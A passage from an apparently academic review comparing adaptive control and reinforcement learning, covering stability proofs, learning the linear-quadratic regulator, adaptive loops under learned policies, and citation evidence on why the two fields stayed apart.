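The estimate therefore never moves further from θ*, and the program doesn't need to be given a set that contains θ*. Since V cannot fall below zero, the sum of e²/(m + |x|²) over all time is finite. If the features are bounded, the sum of e² is finite too, so e goes to zero. The estimate may still settle on the wrong weights unless the features are persistently exciting.

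Gaudio, Gibson and colleagues (2019), in *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning*, liken such a result to constant regret, because the total squared error never exceeds a fixed number however long the program runs. This is much stronger than a √T bound, but it requires the answers to follow the linear formula exactly. When Gibson and Acharya include a bounded disturbance, they have to add leakage to the update, and they prove only that the estimates and errors stay bounded.

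### Why control can't assume bounded signals

Both proofs rely on bounded signals. The regret proof assumes a limit on the gradients from the start, and the Lyapunov proof uses bounded features in its last step. This assumption is harmless when forecasting electricity use, because tomorrow's temperature does not depend on today's forecast. In adaptive control, the features are the plant's own states, so assuming they stay bounded would mean assuming the plant is stable, which is what the engineer set out to prove.

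Take the plant

x(t+1) = ax(t) + u(t),

where a is 3 but the designer knows only that it lies between 0 and 5. If â is the current estimate, the controller u = −âx makes the next state (a − â)x. Learning a is a regression problem with x(t) as the feature. For the shrinking step, D is 5, and suppose the designer takes G to be 50, which is safe as long as x stays within about 3.2 of zero. The step size is then 0.1/√t. For the scaled step, let α = m = 1.

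| Step | State, shrinking step | Estimate of a | State, scaled step | Estimate of a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.30 | 3 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 8.1 | 2.02 | 4.5 | 2.85 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 5 | 0.68 | 2.99 |
| 5 | −15.9 | 0 | 0.005 | 3.00 |
| 6 | −47.7 | 5 | 0.00 | 3.00 |
| 7 | 95.4 | 0 | 0.00 | 3.00 |

With the shrinking step size, the gradient exceeds 50 at time step 3 and the theorem no longer applies. Every later update overshoots, so the estimate jumps between 0 and 5 while the state grows sixfold every two time steps. The estimate stays in its permitted set throughout, but the controller fails to stabilise the plant. A larger G would make the updates smaller and give the state longer to grow before the estimate caught up.

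With the scaled step, the state provably stays bounded. The error in â never grows, and the state can grow only while that error exceeds 1. As long as the state is growing, each update divides the error by at least 2, so the growth soon stops. For larger plants, showing that the state stays bounded is the hard part of the proof. Gibson and Acharya leave it out of their regression example, and they note in a footnote that adaptive control has to prove what they assume.

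### The linear-quadratic regulator with unknown dynamics

In the 2010s, machine-learning theorists studied the linear-quadratic regulator with random noise added to each new state and asked how much data a learner needs when the system's dynamics are unknown.

The obvious method is to fit a model to the data and then design the controller as if the model were exact. Control engineers call this *certainty equivalence*. It can fail badly on a plant that is slightly unstable. Suppose the state grows by 1 per cent a step without control, and the cost is x² + 1000u², which penalises control heavily. The optimal controller is u = −0.042x. If the designer estimates from noisy data that the state shrinks by 10 per cent a step, the same formula gives only u = −0.005x, because a stable plant hardly needs control. The real state then still grows by 0.5 per cent a step.

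Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, proposed a more cautious method that they call Coarse-ID control:

1. Run N separate experiments with random actions, each starting at zero, and fit a linear model by least squares.
2. Calculate how far the model could be from the truth.
3. Find a controller that stabilises every plant within that distance, at the lowest worst-case cost.

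They proved that, with high probability, the controller stabilises the true plant once N is large enough, and that its cost exceeds the optimum by a fraction that shrinks as 1/√N. The proof for the first step requires at least 8(n + p) + 16 log(4/δ) experiments, where n and p are the numbers of state variables and actions and δ is the permitted chance of failure. With three state variables, three actions and a 5 per cent chance of failure, that is 119 experiments. Such a figure was new and useful because earlier theory for adaptive control mostly described what happens as the amount of data goes to infinity. But the proof assumes that the engineer can return the plant to zero 119 times, which is easy in a simulator and often impossible with a plant in operation.

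*Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) then showed that the obvious method, certainty equivalence, is better once the model is accurate enough. Its excess cost is proportional to the square of the model error, so it shrinks as 1/N. In the worked example of the regulator, the broom's lean grows by a factor of 1.2 at each step. If the designer estimates this factor as 1.3, the controller's cost is 1.5 per cent above the optimum. If the estimate is 1.25, the cost is 0.4 per cent above it. Halving the error cuts the excess to about a quarter because the cost curve is flat near its minimum. However, certainty equivalence needs a more accurate model than Coarse-ID control before it is guaranteed to stabilise the plant, so the more cautious Coarse-ID control is worth using when data are scarce.

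### Learning while the plant runs

Researchers have also studied learning from a single run without restarts, as in adaptive control. Regret is then the learner's cost minus the cost the optimal controller would have incurred on the same plant. This differs from regret in prediction, because the optimal controller would also have visited different states.

The learner adds random noise of variance σ² to its actions to keep learning. Over T steps, the noise adds about Tσ² to the regret, while the model error shrinks roughly as 1/(σ√T). With the cautious controller, the model error adds regret at each step in proportion to its size, which sums to √T/σ. The two terms balance when σ² is T^(−1/3), and the regret grows as T^(2/3). With certainty equivalence, the regret added at each step is proportional to the squared error and sums to 1/σ². The two terms then balance when σ² is 1/√T, and the regret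 grows as √T. Over a million steps, ignoring constants, the regret is 10,000 with the cautious controller and 1,000 with certainty equivalence.

An earlier method had achieved √T, but it required solving an optimisation problem that nobody knew how to solve efficiently. Matni, Proutiere and colleagues (2019) add in *From self-tuning regulators to reinforcement learning and back again* that the newer result holds only if the initial model is already accurate enough. *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* (2020) showed that simple random noise is as good a way to explore as any.

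Gibson and Acharya doubt that anyone should use such a controller on a real machine. While the exploration noise is large, an airline would not accept the plant's condition in flight. The noise also has to fade to keep regret low, so learning slows even if the plant later changes. They would rather explore as much as possible in a separate learning phase and then stop learning. Their objection is fair for aircraft, but a controller that stops learning can't adapt to a fault in flight, and adapting to such faults was the original purpose of adaptive control.

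### Model-free methods on the same problem

Most deep reinforcement learning is model-free, so the regulator also offered a way to compare learning with and without a model. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (Recht, 2018) began with a mass that a force pushes along a line. Fitting a model to a single ten-step run gave the system's equations to three digits and a nearly optimal controller. Least-squares policy iteration, which estimates the cost-to-go, did equally well. Policy gradient, which adjusts the controller directly from the rewards it earns, needed thousands of times as much data to learn the controller's two parameters.

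Recht's explanation is that the methods extract different amounts of information from the same data. From each observed step, a model-fitting method gets one equation per state variable, while a method that learns the cost-to-go gets only one in total. Policy gradient uses only the total reward from each run. It is also sensitive to details that should not matter. For example, subtracting a million from every reward leaves the best controller unchanged but can slow the algorithm by a factor of a million.

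The second test was an idealised data centre with three heat sources, each of which warms by about 1 per cent a step without cooling. Controllers from certainty equivalence often failed to stabilise it, while those from Dean and colleagues' cautious method reliably stabilised it. The model-free methods were still far behind, even with ten times as much data. Policy iteration now did worse than random search, probably because it needs a stabilising controller at every iteration, as Kleinman's algorithm does.

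Methods that use models have an advantage on the regulator, however, because the plant really is linear and the learner knows it. On simulated walking robots, for which a good model is much harder to use, Recht and two colleagues matched the best published results with a simple random search that used no model. They concluded that the benchmark tasks were easier than people had believed. But the search was unreliable, and almost a quarter of its runs on the humanoid robot were slow to learn.

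Matni and colleagues report a proof that for some families of plants the model-free methods need more data than certainty equivalence, by a factor of at least the number of state variables. Researchers have since improved the model-free methods. *Sample Complexity of Linear Quadratic Regulator Without Initial Stability* (2025) cites one from the same year that gets within ε of the optimal cost with a number of samples roughly proportional to 1/ε, the rate Mania and colleagues proved for certainty equivalence. The paper itself addresses another weakness of earlier methods, which need a stabilising controller to start from.

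In *What We've Learned to Control*, Recht (2020) made modest claims for this work. Engineers could already solve the regulator problem, and with enough data the best approach was the one they had used since the 1960s to fly satellites, which was to estimate a model and treat it as correct. Proving that this method was nearly optimal took new mathematics, but in Recht's view "it did not bring us closer to solving new challenges in robotics".

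### An adaptive loop under a learned policy

The two approaches can also be combined. A policy from deep reinforcement learning sets what the machine should do, and an adaptive controller underneath makes the machine do it even if the hardware has changed. Vernade and colleagues tried this on Half-Cheetah, the simulated robot whose learned running collapsed when they halved the damping in its joints.

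They first trained a policy that outputs desired joint angles instead of torques, because the right gait stays much the same when the joints loosen. A simple low-level controller turned the difference between the desired and actual angles into a torque. The new policy ran as well as the original before the joints loosened and only slightly better afterwards, so changing the output was not enough.

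They then let the low-level controller adapt. Its reference model was a linear fit to 200,000 steps of the robot's own behaviour before the change. If each joint behaves like a damped spring, its angle θ obeys

θ″ + (2ζω − k)θ′ + (ω² + κ)θ = κr,

where r is the desired angle, ζ measures the damping, ω is the joint's natural frequency, κ is the fixed gain on the angle and k is the gain on the joint's speed, initially zero. Halving ζ reduces the damping term from 2ζω to ζω, and setting k to −ζω restores it. The adaptive rule therefore had to learn only k for each joint. It did so while the robot ran, and the unchanged policy could control the robot effectively again.

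The stability proof did not hold for the running robot. No linear reference model can reproduce the impact of its feet on the ground, so the tracking error became too large to learn from. Vernade and colleagues instead used the error in predicting one step ahead, and they acknowledge that this change "does not preserve theoretical guarantees that apply in the linear setting". They also used a very small learning rate to prevent instability and limited how far the gain could move. The experiment demonstrates the idea well, but they knew which property would change and adapted only the gain that could correct it. A robot with a bent leg would be a harder test. They also note that one could instead continue training the policy after the property changed.

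In *Integration of adaptive control and reinforcement learning for real-time control and learning*, Annaswamy, Guha and colleagues (2021) use a simulation of the undamaged machine under the learned policy as their reference model. The model can therefore be nonlinear and pursue any goal that a reward can express. The adaptive controller makes the real machine follow the simulated one. They still prove that, from any starting state, the real machine's state stays bounded and the difference between the real and simulated states goes to zero.

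The theorem requires most of what adaptive control usually requires, including the matching assumption and a measurement of the full state. It also assumes that the learned policy keeps the simulated machine's state bounded. Simulation is a reasonable way to check this, but a finite number of runs can't prove it, and the training algorithm doesn't guarantee it. Training only encouraged it, through large penalties for leaving the permitted region. The proof therefore covers the step from the simulator to the real machine, but assumes that the policy is stable in the simulator.

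They tested the method on a simulated quadrotor that had to land on a moving platform within ten seconds. When the quadrotor's mass, size and inertia differed by up to 25 per cent from the values used in training, the learned policy alone landed in 48 per cent of trials. With the adaptive loop, it landed in 82 per cent. A policy trained on many randomly altered quadrotors landed in 75 per cent, and a meta-learning method, which trains a network to update the policy, landed in 88 per cent. However, the meta-learning method had trained on the same range of variations, and it did much worse when one propeller suddenly lost thrust, which its training had not included.

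| Thrust lost in one propeller | Policy alone | Meta-learning | With adaptive loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 98% | 97% |
| 10% | 74% | 78% | 88% |
| 25% | 34% | 41% | 73% |
| 50% | 14% | 8% | 54% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 27% |

The adaptive loop helped most with faults that were absent from training, which is good evidence for combining the methods. The proof gives limited assurance about these flights, though, because Annaswamy and colleagues designed the adaptive loop for a linearised quadrotor and tested it on a nonlinear one. The propellers also have limited thrust, which again confines the guarantee for unstable plants to a bounded region. Even where the theorem applies, a quadrotor can miss the platform while its state stays bounded.

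They also point out that imitating an undamaged machine may not be the best plan for a damaged one. A quadrotor with a weak propeller might do better with a slower approach, which the reference model would never produce. They leave to future research how to design a reference that is both stable and optimal for the damaged machine.

### Corresponding assumptions

Many assumptions in one field have close counterparts in the other. Vernade and colleagues compare the matching assumption to *realizability* in machine learning, which holds when the set of policies under consideration contains an optimal one. They also compare persistent excitation to exploration, although adaptive tracking can work without persistent excitation, while Watkins's proof for Q-learning depends on exploration.

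The other two pairs in the table are less alike, but Dean and colleagues combine a worst-case guarantee with a probabilistic one. Their controller has to stabilise every plant within the estimated error, but the true plant lies within that error only with high probability.

| In control | In machine learning | What the assumption or setting determines |
|---|---|---|
| Matching: some parameter setting reproduces the reference model | Realizability: the set of policies contains an optimal one | Whether a right answer is available to the learner |
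| Persistent excitation: the signals vary enough in every direction | Exploration: the learner keeps trying every action in every state | Whether the data can reveal the right answer |
| Plant: usually one run, with real damage | Simulator: millions of runs, with free restarts | What a mistake costs during learning |
| Worst case: every disturbance up to a stated size | Expectation: an average over random outcomes | Which failures the guarantee rules out |

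## How much the two literatures cite each other

Citations between control venues and machine-learning venues would be better evidence than matching ideas that researchers in one field read the other's work, but no published study appears to have counted them. The claim that the two fields' researchers ignored each other's work therefore rests mostly on the impressions of people who know both literatures. Matni and colleagues, for example, wrote in 2019 that it was "imperative that control theorists join the conversation" about machine learning in safety-critical systems, which implies that too few had.

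Studies of other fields show how to test the claim properly, and the reference lists of two recent papers allow a small direct check.

### Control theory on a map of journals

The closest thing to a count of citations between the two literatures predates deep reinforcement learning. In *Maps of random walks on complex networks reveal community structure*, Rosvall and Bergstrom (2007) mapped 6.4 million citations that articles in 6,128 journals made in 2004. They imagined a reader who moves between journals by repeatedly following random references. Their algorithm looks for the grouping of journals that gives the shortest description of the reader's path, which puts journals together if the reader tends to stay among them. It found 88 fields, including separate ones for control theory and computer science.

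This is weak evidence of a divide, because mathematics, statistics and telecommunications are also separate from computer science on the map, and separate fields can still cite each other often. There is even a hint of closeness in the map's placement of the journal IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks in control theory, so at least one part of neural-network research had closer citation ties to control than to computer science in 2004.

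The map also leaves out conferences, where machine-learning researchers publish much of their work. It includes only citations to articles from the previous five years, so it would not count a 2004 paper's citations of the stability proofs of the 1960s.

### How much citation to expect

*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) uses a newer measure that would suit the question better. It divides the number of citations between two subfields by the number expected if authors picked their references at random. For example, if machine-learning papers contained 100,000 references and control papers made up 5 per cent of everything they could have cited, random picking would produce 5,000 references to control. If the real number were 1,000, the ratio would be 0.2.

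The study applied this measure to artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, natural language processing, and web and information retrieval from 2000 to 2024. Computer vision papers cited their own subfield about 5.3 times as often as expected by chance. Ratios between subfields were much lower. The ratio between natural language processing and information retrieval, which both deal with text, stayed above 0.5. Ratios between artificial intelligence and the other subfields were generally between 0.2 and 0.6.

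If control and machine learning papers cited each other only 30 per cent as often as expected by chance (a ratio of 0.3), that would be unremarkable, because researchers in most fields mainly cite their own field. Calling the exchange "limited" therefore requires a comparison with other pairs of fields.

A single ratio would still not show which ideas cross between the fields. *Knowledge Transfer, Knowledge Gaps, and Knowledge Silos in Citation Networks* (Cunningham and Greene, 2024) traces groups of related papers through a citation network as it grows. In explainable AI research, it found that little knowledge passed from the foundational topics to the current ones, and that some application areas were isolated "knowledge silos". The same method could show whether papers that combine control and machine learning influence later work in both fields or mostly cite one another.

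### Two maps of AI safety

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) mapped the vocabulary of AI safety research. They selected 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, from a search completed in November 2023, and linked terms that appeared in the same title or abstract. The terms formed four clusters. One contains safe reinforcement learning, which is concerned with constraints, optimality, convergence and stability. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh write that its emphasis on rigorous control under uncertainty mirrors the principles of control theory.

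Researchers can share a vocabulary without reading each other's work, and they can use the same word for different things, as Buşoniu and colleagues warned about "stability". Some of the resemblance to control theory may also come from papers that control engineers wrote. The database search required a term such as "machine learning" or "reinforcement learning", which excludes adaptive control papers that describe their work only in control engineers' terms. But it would admit many ADP papers, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh report that the cluster includes considerable work on nonlinear systems that uses reinforcement learning for optimal control.

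Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured a different divide, between AI safety and AI ethics. They selected the 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conference venues between 2020 and 2025, and mapped who had co-written them. About 83 per cent of collaborations were within one of the two groups.

None of the 12 venues belongs to control, so these figures don't cover control engineers. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship because citations are a noisy sign of influence, but they acknowledge that co-authorship misses influence through reading. Their method could be applied to control engineers, but this gap would be serious, because a machine-learning researcher can learn Lyapunov's method from a textbook without working with a control engineer.

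Roytburg and Miller's figures can also mislead without a baseline. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, and the figure was still 53 per cent when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. Most of this apparent dependence on a few people therefore comes from the shape of the network and would exist without any divide. Similarly, only 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5 per cent expected by chance, but the figure for pairs of ethics researchers was lower still, at 15.0 per cent.

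### Two reference lists

The totals below are a direct check, counted by hand from the complete reference lists of two 2026 papers on safe reinforcement learning: the survey by Kushwaha and colleagues, and the paper in which Rao and colleagues build a safety margin into the value function. The control venues are the journals IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control and Automatica, the Conference on Decision and Control, and the American Control Conference. The machine-learning venues are the conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and the Journal of Machine Learning Research.

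| | Survey | Value-function paper |
|---|---|---|
| All entries | 124 | 63 |
| In the four control venues | 11 (9%) | 4 (6%) |
| In the four machine-learning venues | 17 (14%) | 24 (38%) |
| With adaptive control or ADP in the title | 0 | 0 |

Both papers cite control research. The survey lists about two entries from control venues for every three from machine-learning venues. Including other control outlets, such as the European Control Conference, raises the control total from 11 to 18 in one paper and from 4 to 7 in the other. The count uses the venue listed for each entry, so it misses machine-learning papers that the survey lists only as preprints.

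Only three of the survey's 11 control entries are about keeping a learning controller safe. Of the other eight, three are about games between several players, two are about distributed optimisation, and three deal with path planning, a power grid and constrained Markov decision processes. The paper closest to ADP in either list is probably a 2022 one on safe reinforcement learning for nonlinear optimal control, published in a chemical engineering journal.

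Both reference lists also include few founding works. Rao and colleagues cite Bellman's *Dynamic Programming* (1957) and Rufus Isaacs's *Differential Games* (1965), an early treatment of control against an opponent, but the survey cites neither. Both lists omit *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2002), a paper in a machine-learning journal in which Theodore Perkins and Andrew Barto combined the two fields.

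This suggests that "mutual neglect" is too broad a description. The two papers draw on control engineers' recent work on safe sets, but not on the two branches of control that have studied learning controllers longest.

A paper's venue is only a rough guide to the community it belongs to. John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy published their 1997 analysis of temporal-difference learning, the kind of update that Q-learning uses, in IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control, so it counts as control even though it is a standard reference in reinforcement learning theory. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) appeared at ICML and counts as machine learning, but it uses a PID controller, the most common type in industry, to adjust the penalty for constraint violations.

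Researchers also cite their own work, so a citation doesn't always mean that one group has learned from another. Jaime Fisac, who wrote the value-function paper with three others, also co-wrote eight of the 63 works it cites, including one of the four in control venues. Fisac already works in both fields, and much of the paper's connection to control theory comes through him.

Two papers are too few to represent a literature, and these two are not a random sample. Both are about safety and come from the machine-learning side, so they can't show how often control engineers cite machine learning. Both are also recent, and a paper from 2017 might have cited more or less control work. Reference lists can also be inaccurate. The survey's list includes two works twice and omits a 2012 work by Moldovan and Abbeel that the survey discusses.

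### Not citing, not using and rediscovering

Researchers can fail to benefit from another field by not citing its work, by citing it without using it, or by rediscovering its results. A citation count detects only the first of these.

The survey by Kushwaha and colleagues describes training without any safety violations as an open problem, and says that a solution would probably have to combine learning with control theory or formal methods. The earlier attempts it names there mostly rely on human overseers or expert guidance. It does not mention adaptive control, although researchers in that field have been proving limits on a plant's state during learning since the 1960s.

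The omission matters less than it may seem, because a bounded state is not necessarily safe. The usual proofs in adaptive control also require equations whose structure the designer knows, while Kushwaha and colleagues are most concerned with high-dimensional tasks. Elsewhere they do cite control work on safe learning, including a method that keeps a quadrotor within its limits.

It is harder to judge whether the survey cites control work without using it, because surveys rarely use the work they cite. Five of its 11 control references appear only in suggestions for future research. For instance, the survey suggests distributed control of power grids as a model for groups of agents that must stay safe without a central supervisor, and says that techniques from networked control "could be applied".

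A small example from the control side is the ADP method of Göhrt and colleagues, which needs a routine to improve the controller and the critic while the plant runs. They remark that regret analysis, the standard tool of online learning, offers other routines, but they name none and use gradient descent, which they consider sufficient for their study.

Some researchers cite and use the other field's work. Rao and colleagues base their safety value on reachability analysis, a control theory method for finding the states from which a system can stay safe regardless of disturbances. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) build barrier functions into policy training because limits on expected cost give no formal guarantee.

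Rediscovery is the hardest to establish because it requires showing that the later researchers did not know the earlier result. The repeated rediscovery of Nagumo's theorem on safe sets is documented, but it did not involve deep reinforcement learning. No documented case seems to exist between control theory and deep RL safety. Parallels such as leakage in adaptive control and regularisation in machine learning are suggestive, but two groups with similar problems can arrive at similar solutions even if they know of each other's work.

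Researchers who use an old method in a new paper have not necessarily rediscovered it. The machine-learning theorists who analysed certainty equivalence, for example, knew where it came from, and Recht acknowledged that engineers had long used it.

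## Explanations for the separation

Citation counts can show that researchers seldom use a neighbouring field's work, but they can't explain why. People who know both fields attribute the separation to differences in where each side tested its ideas and what it accepted as success, and to how universities and journals divided the subject. Each side may also have reasonably neglected the other's methods because they did not fit its own problems. All of these explanations may be partly true, but each implies something different about what should have brought the fields together.

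### Simulators and physical plants

Vernade and colleagues first point to the environments in which the two fields worked. Reinforcement learning developed in computer science, where an agent could interact with a simulator millions of times, often without any requirement to be safe or stable. Researchers therefore judged an algorithm by how fast it converged and how much data it needed. Control engineers designed for machines in actual use and put stability, safety and robustness first, while optimality was "often a luxury". Buşoniu and colleagues add that AI researchers could leave out limits on overshoot during learning partly because playing a board game badly does no harm.

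Control engineers also had technical reasons to distrust simulators. Ben Recht sets some out in *Reticulating Splines* (2026), a post for a graduate seminar. A policy can learn to exploit quirks of the simulator that the real machine lacks. The model also has to be accurate where it matters once the controller is running, and engineers usually can't know in advance where that is. For example, without control, the plant dx/dt = −x + 100u settles and the plant dx/dt = x + 100u runs away, so a simulator that confused them would look badly wrong. Under the controller u = −x, though, the states shrink at the rates 101x and 99x, and the confusion hardly matters. By contrast, the tenth-of-a-second delay in the adaptive control example was a small modelling error that made the loop unstable once the gain was high.

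Testing one error at a time can also mislead. In a textbook model of a spinning satellite with two actuators, the controlled state obeys

dx₁/dt = −(1 + p)x₁ − 10px₂
dx₂/dt = 10qx₁ − (1 + q)x₂,

where p and q are the relative errors in the actuators' strengths. If only one actuator is wrong, the state dies away even when that actuator has lost 99 per cent of its strength. If the first is 10 per cent too strong and the second 10 per cent too weak, the state slowly grows without limit. Random testing would rarely find this. If both errors are equally likely to take any value between −10 and 10 per cent, only about one combination in 40,000 is unstable. *Robust control*, the branch of control theory that designs for every error up to a stated size, has a tool for finding such combinations, the structured singular value.

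If simulators caused the split, researchers should have changed their methods when they moved to real machines, and the two traditions should have converged first in robotics, where both groups work on hardware that can break. The evidence is mixed. In 2018 Buşoniu and colleagues wrote that AI researchers handled the stability of robots heuristically, without proofs. Recht describes the usual practice in 2026 as training a policy in a simulator, deploying it, and adding code to the simulator when something goes wrong. But an expensive robot always runs with its low-level feedback controllers switched on, to protect the robot and the people near it. Robotics has therefore combined the two traditions in its machines, though usually without a proof that covers the combination. Nobody appears to have measured whether this happened sooner than in other fields.

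This explanation fits ADP less well, because ADP researchers also tested mostly in simulation but still required stability proofs. Working with physical plants can explain why control engineers first wanted proofs, but not why they kept requiring them for simulated systems such as a pole on a cart.

### Proofs and benchmark scores

Vernade and colleagues' other explanation is cultural. In control, a valuable contribution typically comes with a mathematical guarantee, usually one derived by hand. Control researchers did not widely accept guarantees found by computer until fairly recently. In reinforcement learning, success means a high score on a standard benchmark or a solution to a complex task that classical methods can't handle.

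They connect the second attitude with Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", in which he argues that general methods that exploit massive computation eventually outperform methods built on features that people designed. Someone who believes this has little reason to spend a year finding a Lyapunov function for one robot, because a general method with more computation will probably do better. In *At least it's an ethos?*, Recht (2026) writes more rudely that people in AI "just do stuff" and patch the bugs, expecting systems to become more robust as they become more capable, while control theorists want to see advanced mathematics before anyone builds anything.

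"The Bitter Lesson" describes this culture better than it explains its origin. The essay came out two years after constrained policy optimization, when the two literatures were already separate. Sutton, who wrote it, was also one of the people who told control engineers in 1992 that reinforcement learning was a form of adaptive control, so he evidently saw no conflict between general methods and an interest in control.

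No one had clearly demonstrated the bitter lesson on control tasks by then either. Buşoniu and colleagues cite a 2017 study of common benchmarks in which simpler function approximators learned faster than neural networks and gave more robust policies. The neural networks had overfitted to the usual starting states and did badly from others. The benchmark scores were also unreliable, because implementation details that papers did not mention could matter more than the parameters under study, and many papers reported too few repetitions for statistically significant results. However, the bitter lesson is about what happens as computation grows, so results on small benchmarks can't refute it.

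Different standards do not fully explain the separation, because machine-learning venues have published plenty of proofs, including analyses of the linear-quadratic regulator and stability guarantees for Wallace and Si's recent algorithms. Machine learning's preference for benchmarks probably did more to shape which questions people asked than to keep proofs out.

The two fields also write their objectives differently. According to Buşoniu and colleagues, AI researchers often assume that rewards are bounded. Control engineers don't, because they want the penalty to grow without limit if the state does. Suppose the penalty for deviation is at most 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.99. The total discounted penalty for letting the system run away is then at most 100. If the effort of bringing it back would add a penalty of 150, the optimal policy is to let it go. Bounded rewards make it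 easier to prove that learning converges, but they can also make it optimal to leave a system unstable.

### Departments, journals and vocabulary

In *reinforcement learning through the optimization lens* (2018), Recht defined reinforcement learning as the study of how to use past data to improve the future manipulation of a dynamical system, then remarked that this was control theory. A slide headed "Disciplinary Biases" listed what separated the two fields. The first four rows below come from that slide, and the others from Buşoniu and colleagues and from Vernade and colleagues.

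| | Control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Departments | Mainly aerospace, electrical and mechanical engineering | Computer science |
| Where to publish | IEEE Transactions | Science |
| Typical variables | Continuous | Discrete |
| Actions come from | A model | Data |
| State and action | x and u | s and a |
| Next state | A function of state and action, plus a disturbance | A draw from a probability distribution |
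| "Model-based" | Uses a model from the start | Learns a model from data |
| A task that never restarts | "Continuous" | "Continuing" |

The last row is easy to misread because "continuous" in reinforcement learning usually describes states and actions that can take any value in a range.

Teaching and surveys were divided along the same lines. Buşoniu and colleagues found that surveys of reinforcement learning nearly always covered either the AI methods or ADP. The exceptions were mostly about model predictive control, in which the controller repeatedly plans a short way ahead. In *Maximum Principles*, Recht (2026) complains that AI classes treat control as one more optimisation problem, in which students write down a model and a goal and run a standard learning algorithm. Robust control, the part of control theory most concerned with errors in the model, is seldom taught, and Recht is unsure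 whether Berkeley ever teaches it.

The division was never complete. In *From Learning and Control to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2019 talk at MIT, Recht recalled four graduate courses there, on estimation, statistical learning, complex systems and convex optimisation. Recht considered all four prerequisites for modern reinforcement learning, but had never taken a course on reinforcement learning itself.

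If separate institutions kept the two fields apart, individual attempts to connect them should have failed and shared institutions should have succeeded. Two early attempts were the 1992 paper by Sutton, Barto and Williams and the 1996 book *Neuro-Dynamic Programming*, and neither closed the gap. But engineers had another reason to pass over the 1992 paper, since they could not let Q-learning keep trying every action in every state at an operating refinery.

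According to Recht in 2019, deep reinforcement learning simply put deep networks into methods whose ideas "have been here since NDP", the book *Neuro-Dynamic Programming*. The book's ideas had therefore reached machine learning, but readers could absorb them without taking up the control engineers' concern with stability, which received less attention in the book.

Shared institutions came much later. *Machine learning in the wild* (Beyer, 2015) still introduced an interview with Recht as "a bridge between robust control and reinforcement learning". The Learning for Dynamics and Control conference, founded in 2019, gave people from both fields a common place to publish. In the MIT talk, Recht announced its 2020 meeting, planned for Berkeley with Recht and the control engineer Claire Tomlin as local organisers. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, also invited a talk on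 control in 2019, *Feedback Control Perspectives on Learning*. According to its abstract, feedback control had achieved "super-human performance" for decades.

The two fields now also overlap in teaching and editorial work. Lecture slides from Stanford ASL (2026) cover model-reference adaptive control and model-free reinforcement learning in one course. According to biographies published by INFORMS, an operations research society, Vernade's co-authors include Miroslav Krstic, editor-in-chief of IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control, and Csaba Szepesvári, who leads DeepMind's Foundations team.

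Yet they wrote in 2026 that "a significant gap persists between the two communities". Seven years of a joint conference had evidently not convinced them that the gap had closed, though people who write a tutorial to bridge a gap are likely to find it large. It is also hard to tell how much the conference changed, because its founders already worked across both fields. It may have been a result of convergence as much as a cause.

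### Problems the proofs did not cover

In the MIT talk, Recht described machine learning as a way to use data when the environment, sensors or models are too complex, and control as a way to use feedback when they are uncertain. Another post from the seminar, *Small World Models* (2026), calls the assumption of a "reasonably reliable, reasonably simple dynamical system" the backbone of control engineering. The office-cleaning robot does not fit that assumption. On this view, machine-learning researchers ignored control theory because its guarantees did not apply to their problems.

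Buşoniu and colleagues give a more fundamental reason. AI researchers usually assume that they know nothing about the dynamics, and without some knowledge nobody can supply a controller that stabilises the plant from the start. Suppose the plant is

dx/dt = x + bu,

where b is either 1 or −1. Every controller u = −kx that stabilises the plant for one value of b destabilises it for the other. The learner has to experiment, and the first experiment may push the wrong way. Nussbaum's adaptive method copes with an unknown sign, but at a price. So the difference in assumptions was more than a matter of taste, because a researcher who refuses to assume anything gives up most of what control theory could prove.

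Buşoniu and colleagues also observe that this attitude leads AI researchers to disregard knowledge that they do have. That is much harder to defend.

If it was rational to neglect control theory, researchers should still have borrowed its methods where they fitted, and they often did. Machine-learning theorists eagerly took up the linear-quadratic regulator, and robotics researchers kept the standard feedback loops at the joints. Rational neglect can also explain why people are content to patch failures as they appear. As Recht observes in *Reticulating Splines*, the software habit of fixing mistakes afterwards "drives the old control theorists mad", but it has worked well so far. The habit is sensible when failures do little damage and show up quickly.

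The safety benchmarks are the main evidence against rational neglect. Constrained policy optimization and Safety Gym used simulated robots whose equations were already in the simulator. The simplest robot in the 2017 experiments had nine state variables, few enough for barrier functions to handle easily. Yet both papers compared their algorithms only with other reinforcement learning methods. Ray, Achiam and Amodei regarded their tasks as practice for a world too hard to simulate, which justifies hiding the equations from the agent but not leaving out a comparison with a controller that uses them. That comparison would have shown how much less safe the agent was without the equations.

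Rational neglect should also fade as proofs reach larger systems, which is what researchers who work on neural certificates are attempting.

### How far apart the fields really were

Some researchers doubt that there is much separation to explain. In *Lessons from Adaptive Control*, Annaswamy (2021) says that adaptive control and machine learning "evolved in parallel", with significant overlap in their goals, problem statements and tools. Recht goes further, arguing that reinforcement learning for robotics is still optimal control, and that the only modern departure is that people leave the equations of motion to the simulator instead of writing them down.

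Recht's best evidence is a method that Arthur Bryson published in 1962. It simulates the system under a sequence of actions, works backwards to find how a small change in each action would affect the total cost, and adjusts the actions to reduce that cost. In the broom example from the linear-quadratic regulator, suppose the lean starts at 10 and the hand stays still for two steps. The lean grows to 12 and then 14.4. The cost, which is the sum of the squares of all three leans and both actions, is 451.

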